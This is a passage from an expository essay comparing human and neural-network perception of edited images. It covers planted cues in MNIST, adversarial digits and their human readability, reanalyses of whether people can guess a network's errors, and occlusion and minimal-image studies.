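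The network learned all four. In a further experiment, Malhotra and colleagues told participants what the cue was, showed them examples, gave them three seconds per image and offered a larger bonus, but accuracy for the single patch and the single segment stayed at chance. Poor eyesight was not the reason, because in a pilot study people who had seen a highlighted patch could point to the same position in a second image with a median error of a quarter of a patch's width. Malhotra and colleagues think comparing so many details between images exceeds people's working memory.

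These results are good evidence that people can overlook a visible, perfectly reliable cue even when there is no better one nearby. They apply less well to Binary shiftMNIST, because the useful patch was one of dozens, whereas the planted pixel is a lone dot beside a digit. Someone who knew that the dot's position gave the answer could probably learn the ten positions. People more likely ignore the dot because they already know how to read digits, whereas the network starts untrained. People also don't always prefer shape. When the colour of the whole figure and its shape were equally reliable, 13 of 25 participants went by colour.

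### From planted cues to ordinary MNIST

A planted cue shows what a network can learn to rely on, but not what a network trained on ordinary MNIST does rely on, because that network had no such pixel to learn from. The best single pixel there for telling 0 from 1 is presumably in the middle of the digit, where people look too. Weaker cues, such as the amount of ink, are much less reliable than a planted pixel, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that a network's reliance on a cue can fall steeply once the cue is sometimes wrong.

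Planting a cue in the training images can test whether a method for finding cues works, because the right answer is known. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) adds a watermark to every 6 in a training set drawn from 5,000 MNIST digits, then scatters it over all ten digits in one of its test sets. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) plants a marker in MNIST images for a classifier that also receives text. The area its attribution method highlighted scored 0.97 for overlap with the marker, where 1 means identical areas, and the best competing method scored 0.56. The test used at most 15 images per group, and only those where the classifier demonstrably followed the marker. If a method misses a planted marker, there is little reason to trust it when it finds no cues in ordinary digits. A method that finds a conspicuous marker may still miss a faint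 cue spread over many pixels.

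## What people see in the same edited images

Step 3 of the argument from a deletion test is that people shown the same image do not use the cue. Experimenters often assume this when the cue is a faint speck or a scatter of dots. But "people ignore it" can mean three things, each of which needs its own test: they don't see the cue, they see it but don't use it, or they could use it if asked.

| Claim about people | How to test it |
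|---|---|
| They don't see the cue | Show the image with and without the cue, and ask whether the two versions differ and where |
| They see it but don't use it | Have some people read the digit with the cue and others read it without, and compare the answers |
| They could use it if asked | Describe the cue, train people with feedback, or have them guess the classifier's answer |

Suppose the toy classifier's speck is bright enough to see. A person shown a stem with the speck and one without it will notice the difference but read both as a 1, while the toy classifier labels the one with the speck "7". If told that specks go with 7s, the person could sort the images the same way. A network that relies on the speck is therefore using a cue that people normally ignore but could use, which is a much weaker finding than if people couldn't use it at all.

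People can also see and know about a cue without using it, as Malhotra and colleagues' participants did with the single patch. When several features of a figure predicted its category, they learned to use only one. Someone who doesn't use a cue may have found another one first.

### Matching the conditions

A fair comparison gives people and the network the same images and the same possible answers. But an ordinary digit network can't answer that there is no digit, as a person can. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, dealt with this by changing the networks' last step so that each digit had its own probability and the ten probabilities no longer had to add up to 1. People rated how likely each digit was to be in the image, and could rate several digits highly or none.

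The answer screen can influence how people classify images. In a much-cited earlier experiment, people appeared to classify objects by shape and convolutional networks by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to go by shape. In their own experiment, participants chose from an alphabetical list of names and could click a "not clear" button.

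Viewing time also affects how well people recognize images. Many experiments show an image for 150 or 200 milliseconds and then cover it with noise, to limit the feedback between brain areas that follows the first response. This makes people more comparable with a network that passes each image through its layers once, but it underestimates what they could do with more time. The disadvantage is probably greatest for images with missing parts. In 2019, *Beyond core object recognition* compared people with an ordinary convolutional network and a recurrent one, in which units also send signals back within their layer. Both networks matched people when nothing covered the objects, but only the recurrent one matched them when objects were partly covered. If people need extra processing to recognize a partly covered object, a short exposure limits it.

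Experimenters also have to decide how much practice to allow. In *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020), 65 people studied 15 ordinary examples of each category, classified three more with feedback, and then labelled altered images at their own speed. Golan and colleagues gave no feedback at all. Experimenters have to withhold feedback on the altered images to find out whether people already use a cue, because giving it would test whether they can learn the cue.

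People should also label the unedited images, since they make mistakes on those too. *HueManity* (2025) has a more thorough control. Its 16 volunteers and nine AI models received the same instructions and the same images of letters and digits hidden in patterns of dots. Each image came in two visual conditions. The design separates a failure to group the dots from a failure to read the character.

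### Blanking a few pixels of ink

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* that removing a little ink can change the label a network gives a digit. They used a simplified LeNet-5 that got 99.41 per cent of the MNIST test images right. In 9,000 cases, they chose a wrong label for a digit and tried to produce it by setting selected pixels to 0, which is deletion with black fill. The network gave the intended wrong label in 64.7 per cent of cases, and the average change was 3.62 per cent of the pixels, or about 28 out of 784.

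The change is larger relative to the ink, because an average MNIST digit has only about 150 inked pixels, and 28 is nearly a fifth of them. Some of the deletions may also have removed a stroke that people need to recognize the digit, as erasing the left arcs of an 8 does.

That can't explain every case. In a smaller test with one image of each digit, darkening pixels produced all 90 possible changes of label. The network therefore labeled one partly erased 1 as an 8, and other remnants of the same 1 as each of the eight other wrong digits. A person could hardly see most of these digits in what was left of a single stroke.

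Adding ink was more effective than erasing it. When Papernot and colleagues raised pixels to full brightness, the network gave the wrong label they intended in 97.1 per cent of cases, with about 32 pixels changed on average. They suggest that erasing works less well because it leaves the network with less information for reaching the wrong label. A simpler explanation is that a digit image has far more blank pixels to fill than inked ones to erase.

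### Could people still read the digits?

Papernot and colleagues then asked 349 online workers whether each of a set of images showed a digit and, if so, which one. They ran three tests, on unaltered digits, on digits with varying numbers of changed pixels, and on digits whose pixels they had changed by varying amounts. (The groups add up to 461, so some people presumably took part in more than one test.)

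| Images | Digits read correctly |
|---|---|
| unaltered | 95.3% |
| brightened, up to 14.29% of pixels changed | 90% |
| brightened, more than 14.29% changed | 71% |
| pixels darkened fully to black | 90.5% |
| pixels brightened fully to white | 90% |

The first three rows come from the first two tests, and the last two rows come from the third. The test that varied how many pixels were changed found that people read most digits correctly until about a seventh of the image had changed. It included only brightened digits, so this result doesn't apply to deletion.

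The 90.5 per cent for darkened digits does apply, but Papernot and colleagues don't report how many pixels they darkened in those images or whether the network misread the images. Darkening produced the intended label in under two-thirds of the 9,000 cases, so the sample may well have included digits that the network still read correctly. People also misread 9.5 per cent of the darkened digits, about twice the 4.7 per cent for unaltered ones. If they gave the same wrong labels as the network, the deletions had removed something that people use too, but the published figures don't include which wrong labels people gave.

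Papernot and colleagues tested whether people could read the altered digits. They didn't test whether people noticed the changes, so their conclusion that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation" goes beyond what they tested. A person can easily see thirty white pixels scattered around a 7 and still read it. They also remark that darkening pixels seems harder to detect than brightening them. This is plausible, because a black pixel inside a stroke looks like a thin patch of ink, but they didn't test it. Their results are evidence that most people don't depend on the altered pixels to read a digit when the rest of it is there.

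### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could use the altered pixels if asked. They took 100 altered digits from Papernot and colleagues' paper and told people that a machine had misread them. Participants saw each altered digit with ten normal ones and picked the one they thought was the machine's answer. They could not choose the original digit, so they had a one-in-nine chance of guessing right. Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people and kept 164, after excluding those who didn't finish or who answered too fast.

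They report that 89 per cent of these people matched the machine more often than chance, and that matches were more frequent than chance on 73 per cent of the images. They conclude that people can anticipate the machine's mistakes even when a digit is clearly recognisable.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data from Zhou and Firestone's digit experiment and found that the average person matched the machine on only 16 per cent of the digits, compared with 11.1 per cent by chance. They also reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's other experiments, most of which used *fooling images*, patterns that look like no particular object but that a network labels with confidence.

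| Images | Choices | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| fooling patterns | 2 labels | 74.2% | 50% |
| fooling patterns | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| patterns like television static | 8 images | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| altered digits | 9 digits | 16% | 11.1% |

The 89 per cent and the 16 per cent are both correct, and simple probability shows how they fit together. With 100 digits and a one-in-nine chance on each, a person needs at least 12 matches to be above chance. If the probability of a match is p for every digit, the probability of getting at least 12 is

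Σ C(100, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, added up from k = 12 to 100

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k digits out of 100. For someone who guesses blindly, p is 1/9 and the sum is 0.43. For someone with p = 0.16, it is 0.89. So 89 per cent of people scoring above chance is just what we would expect if everyone had the same slight ability.

If each of the 164 people had a 16 per cent chance of matching the machine's answer on every image, about 95 per cent of the images should have scored above chance, but only 73 per cent did. People could evidently tell the machine's answer from some altered digits but not from others.

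Dujmović and colleagues also showed that people's agreement with a network depends on which wrong answers they are offered. One fooling pattern contains a bright orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano". When the alternatives were random, people agreed with the network on 49.8 per cent of ten such patterns. When the alternatives shared an obvious feature with the pattern, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5 per cent, where chance would give 25 per cent. The network chose its label from a thousand options with over 99 per cent confidence. People apparently used colour and curvature to rule out unlikely answers, but could seldom narrow the choice further.

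People were shown patterns made to fool a network trained on MNIST and chose one of the ten digits for each. Their choices matched the network's labels no more often than chance for patterns that a program had built pixel by pixel, and only slightly more often for more regular ones. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that networks often rely on features that people "can see but ignore".

Zhou and Firestone suggested that people may fail to decipher some images because the changes are too faint for human eyes to see or even for the screen to display. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because people agreed with the network on some patterns but not on others made by the same program.

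Neither paper shows whether people use the altered pixels when they read a digit normally, because Zhou and Firestone did not allow the normal answer. Papernot and colleagues' study is better evidence on that question and suggests that people mostly don't. The reanalysis estimates that when people are asked to use these pixels, they make about five extra matches per hundred digits. The effect is real but small, and the participants had no training. In the experiment with television static, accuracy rose over the eight trials even without feedback, so practice might also raise the figure for digits.

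Zhou and Firestone explain the overlap by distinguishing between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A network can't make this distinction because it has to pick the nearest label. A test by Papernot and colleagues fits this explanation. They ran their brightening method on a blank image, and for four of the ten digits (0, 2, 3 and 5), the added pixels formed a digit that people could clearly recognise. Ink added to a 4 to make the network label it "2" may therefore contain a faint 2.

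But this explanation concerns added ink, and the dispute probably does too. Zhou and Firestone say that up to 14 per cent of the pixels in their digits had changed. Papernot and colleagues show brightened digits with at most 13.78 per cent of the pixels changed, so these are probably the same digits. This leaves open whether people could guess the network's label for a digit with pixels removed.

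### When people see no digit, or disagree

Golan and colleagues compared people with networks without assuming that any answer was correct. They took two digit classifiers, A and B, and adjusted an image until A detected a 3 in it and B a 7. They scored each image by the smallest of four numbers:

min(A's probability of 3, 1 − A's probability of 7, B's probability of 7, 1 − B's probability of 3)

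If classifier A gives 0.9 to "3" and 0.1 to "7", while classifier B gives 0.8 to "7" and 0.1 to "3", the score is 0.8. The score is high only if the two classifiers are confident in different digits, so at least one of them disagrees with whatever people see in the image.

Thirty people rated 720 such images and 100 ordinary MNIST digits. The images mostly looked meaningless to people when both classifiers were of the usual kind, which learn only to map images to labels. One of these classifiers had also been trained on images that weren't digits, but it still detected digits in patterns where people saw none. The networks could answer "none" in this experiment, so having to choose a digit doesn't explain all such errors.

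Unlike the usual classifiers, the one that best predicted people's ratings learns what images of each digit look like, then checks which digit could best have produced the image it receives. It predicted a person's ratings less accurately than the average of the other participants' ratings did. On ordinary MNIST digits, the usual classifiers were better at predicting what people saw. They disagreed with people mostly on strange images. A digit with many deleted pixels may also count as strange, which is another reason to test people on the edited images.

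In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated digits that lay between two labels for one network, or that two networks classified differently. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people for 19,943 images. People disagreed on more than half of the images. In nearly 80 per cent of cases, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two digits the researchers had aimed for.

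Each image had only about six readers, so these figures are rough. An image counted as ambiguous if at least 10 per cent of its readers chose each of the two digits. If five of six readers chose one digit, a single answer for the other was enough.

Before one network was trained on people's answers, its uncertainty was almost unrelated to how divided people were, with a correlation of 0.08. After training, the correlation rose to 0.74. The initial correlation may be unusually low because the researchers generated the images to make the networks uncertain or contradictory, which leaves little natural variation to compare with people's. But the later correlation shows that a network can learn which digits people find ambiguous.

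One person's reading is a poor standard in a deletion test. When a network changes its label for a partly blanked 7 to a 1, the change is not unusual if four in ten people also read the image as a 1, but it needs explaining if nobody does.

### Objects in pieces and behind stripes

Recent studies that compare people and networks more closely use pictures of objects instead of digits. Their numbers don't apply to MNIST, but the studies show how people cope when part of an image is missing.

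In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) reduced drawings of objects to scattered fragments of their outlines. Fifty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from 12 categories, so guessing would be right 8.3 per cent of the time. The table gives values calculated from the curves that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to the results. The last column covers models whose final layer they refitted on 120 fragmented pictures.

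| Share of the fragments shown | People | Models without refitting | Models with a refitted last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

The models without refitting scored barely above chance, which is how Lonnqvist and colleagues summarise the models as a whole. The refitted models did about as well as people on the sparsest pictures but improved much less when fragments were added. Much of the trouble the models had without refitting was apparently due to fragmented drawings being unfamiliar.

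GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, came close to human accuracy without refitting, so the gap isn't universal. Across 1,038 models, performance correlated strongly with the number of training images (r = 0.81). Both people and models did better when the fragments were short lines that followed the outline than when they were dots in the same places. If the same is true of digits, people should find short pieces of a stroke easier to read than the same amount of ink in isolated pixels.

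Burgert and colleagues disrupted one kind of information at a time while keeping the objects in view. They cut photographs into a 3×3 or 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces, smoothed away the texture, or removed the colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same photographs into 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a share of what each achieved on the original photographs.

| | 3×3 pieces shuffled | 6×6 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
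|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

CLIP, which was trained on captioned photographs, had nearly the same profile as people. The two ResNet50s have the same design, so most of the older network's trouble with small pieces came from how it was trained. A difference between people and one network on a deletion test may also disappear if the network is trained differently. However, people and CLIP could still be using different cues to succeed on the same altered photographs.

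Both experiments removed information without making anything look covered. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) placed horizontal stripes over 80 photographs. The stripes were black or matched a colour in the object or the surrounding scene. Participants saw a covered photograph and then an unobstructed one, each for 150 milliseconds, and judged whether they showed the same kind of object.

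| Stripes | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 93.0% |
| black | 87.4% |
| object colour | 87.1% |
| scene colour | 85.5% |

These scores understate the loss because guessing alone gives 50 per cent. If people guessed whenever they failed to recognise the object, they recognised about 86 per cent of objects without stripes and 71 to 75 per cent of those with stripes. The 165 people analysed were also a selected group, because King and colleagues had excluded anyone who got less than 75 per cent of the answers right.

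Networks had to choose among 1,000 labels for the same photographs, so their accuracy can't be compared with people's. It is more informative to compare which stripe colours lowered accuracy most. People and most of the transformers did worst with stripes in a scene colour, while older convolutional networks did worst with black ones. The fill value that disturbs a network most may therefore not be the one that disturbs people most, and a deletion test with a single fill could exaggerate or hide the difference between networks and people. For people, though, stripe colour changed accuracy by only about two percentage points.

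### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models take pictures as well as text and answer in words, so an experimenter can give them the same instructions as people. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut up, recombined and overlaid Chinese characters and English words but kept them readable to people. The models they tested read clean text well, but did much worse on the altered text and often gave unrelated answers. The parts of the characters were still visible, so the models apparently had trouble putting them together.

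*CAPTURe* (2025) instead had models and people count objects when something covered part of the scene. On photographs, people's counts were off by 3.8 per cent on average, and the models' error was about seven times as large. Occlusion explains only a small part of that gap. It added about six percentage points to the models' error, and they counted poorly even when everything was visible.

These results are for tasks with words and counting, on models from 2025 and earlier. Neither study deleted parts of a handwritten digit. A direct test would show a current model and a group of people the same partly blanked MNIST digits, with "none" as an allowed answer.

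### The smallest piece that is enough

Researchers have also looked for the smallest part of a photograph that people can recognise. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum, 2020) describes an earlier study in which Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs of objects step by step and showed each crop to new people. A *minimal recognisable configuration* is a patch that people can recognise, but not if its size or resolution is reduced by 20 per cent. It is a human counterpart of a sufficient input subset, limited to one square piece of the image.

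People's accuracy fell sharply at this boundary. The networks in the earlier study declined more smoothly, which suggested that human vision works differently. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum found a sharp drop in networks too. They trained a separate network for each of 16 patch sizes on small grey photographs, and let it pick the most informative patch. For 3,492 of 5,000 test images, confidence in the right label fell by more than 0.5 between two consecutive patch sizes.

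This weakens the case for a special human mechanism but doesn't rule one out. Each size had its own network, so some of the drops may come from differences between separately trained networks. A network's confidence can also change abruptly when the underlying log-odds change only moderately, and the human figures were the shares of people who answered correctly, not confidence.

Carrasco, Hogan and Pérez (2020), in *Laconic Image Classification*, compared the smallest images that people and networks could label, then tested each group on the other's images. They reduced photographs by cropping, lowering the resolution or using fewer colours, and measured the remaining information by the size of the compressed file. More than 500 people took part. People needed 54 to 59 per cent as much information as the best network when colour or resolution was reduced, but 143 per cent as much when the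 photographs were cropped.

The cropping result suggests that networks can label an object from a smaller region than people can, but the procedures differed. The program reduced an image until the network failed, whereas people started from a blank image and added information until they felt ready to answer. A cautious person would therefore ask for more than they needed.

Carrasco and colleagues tested people and networks on each other's minimal images, which held just enough information for the original person or network to recognise them. People labelled at least 74 per cent of the networks' minimal images correctly, whichever network and reduction they came from. On people's minimal images, the best network's accuracy fell as low as 29 per cent.

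People, rather than the network, mostly failed on the CIFAR-10 dots. The search that chose those dots could keep or delete any pixel, whereas Carrasco and colleagues could only crop the whole photograph or make it coarser. Their edits were therefore much less likely to preserve a pattern that works for one network but means nothing to people. A fair test would also use a search to find the pixels most useful to people, then test the network on them.
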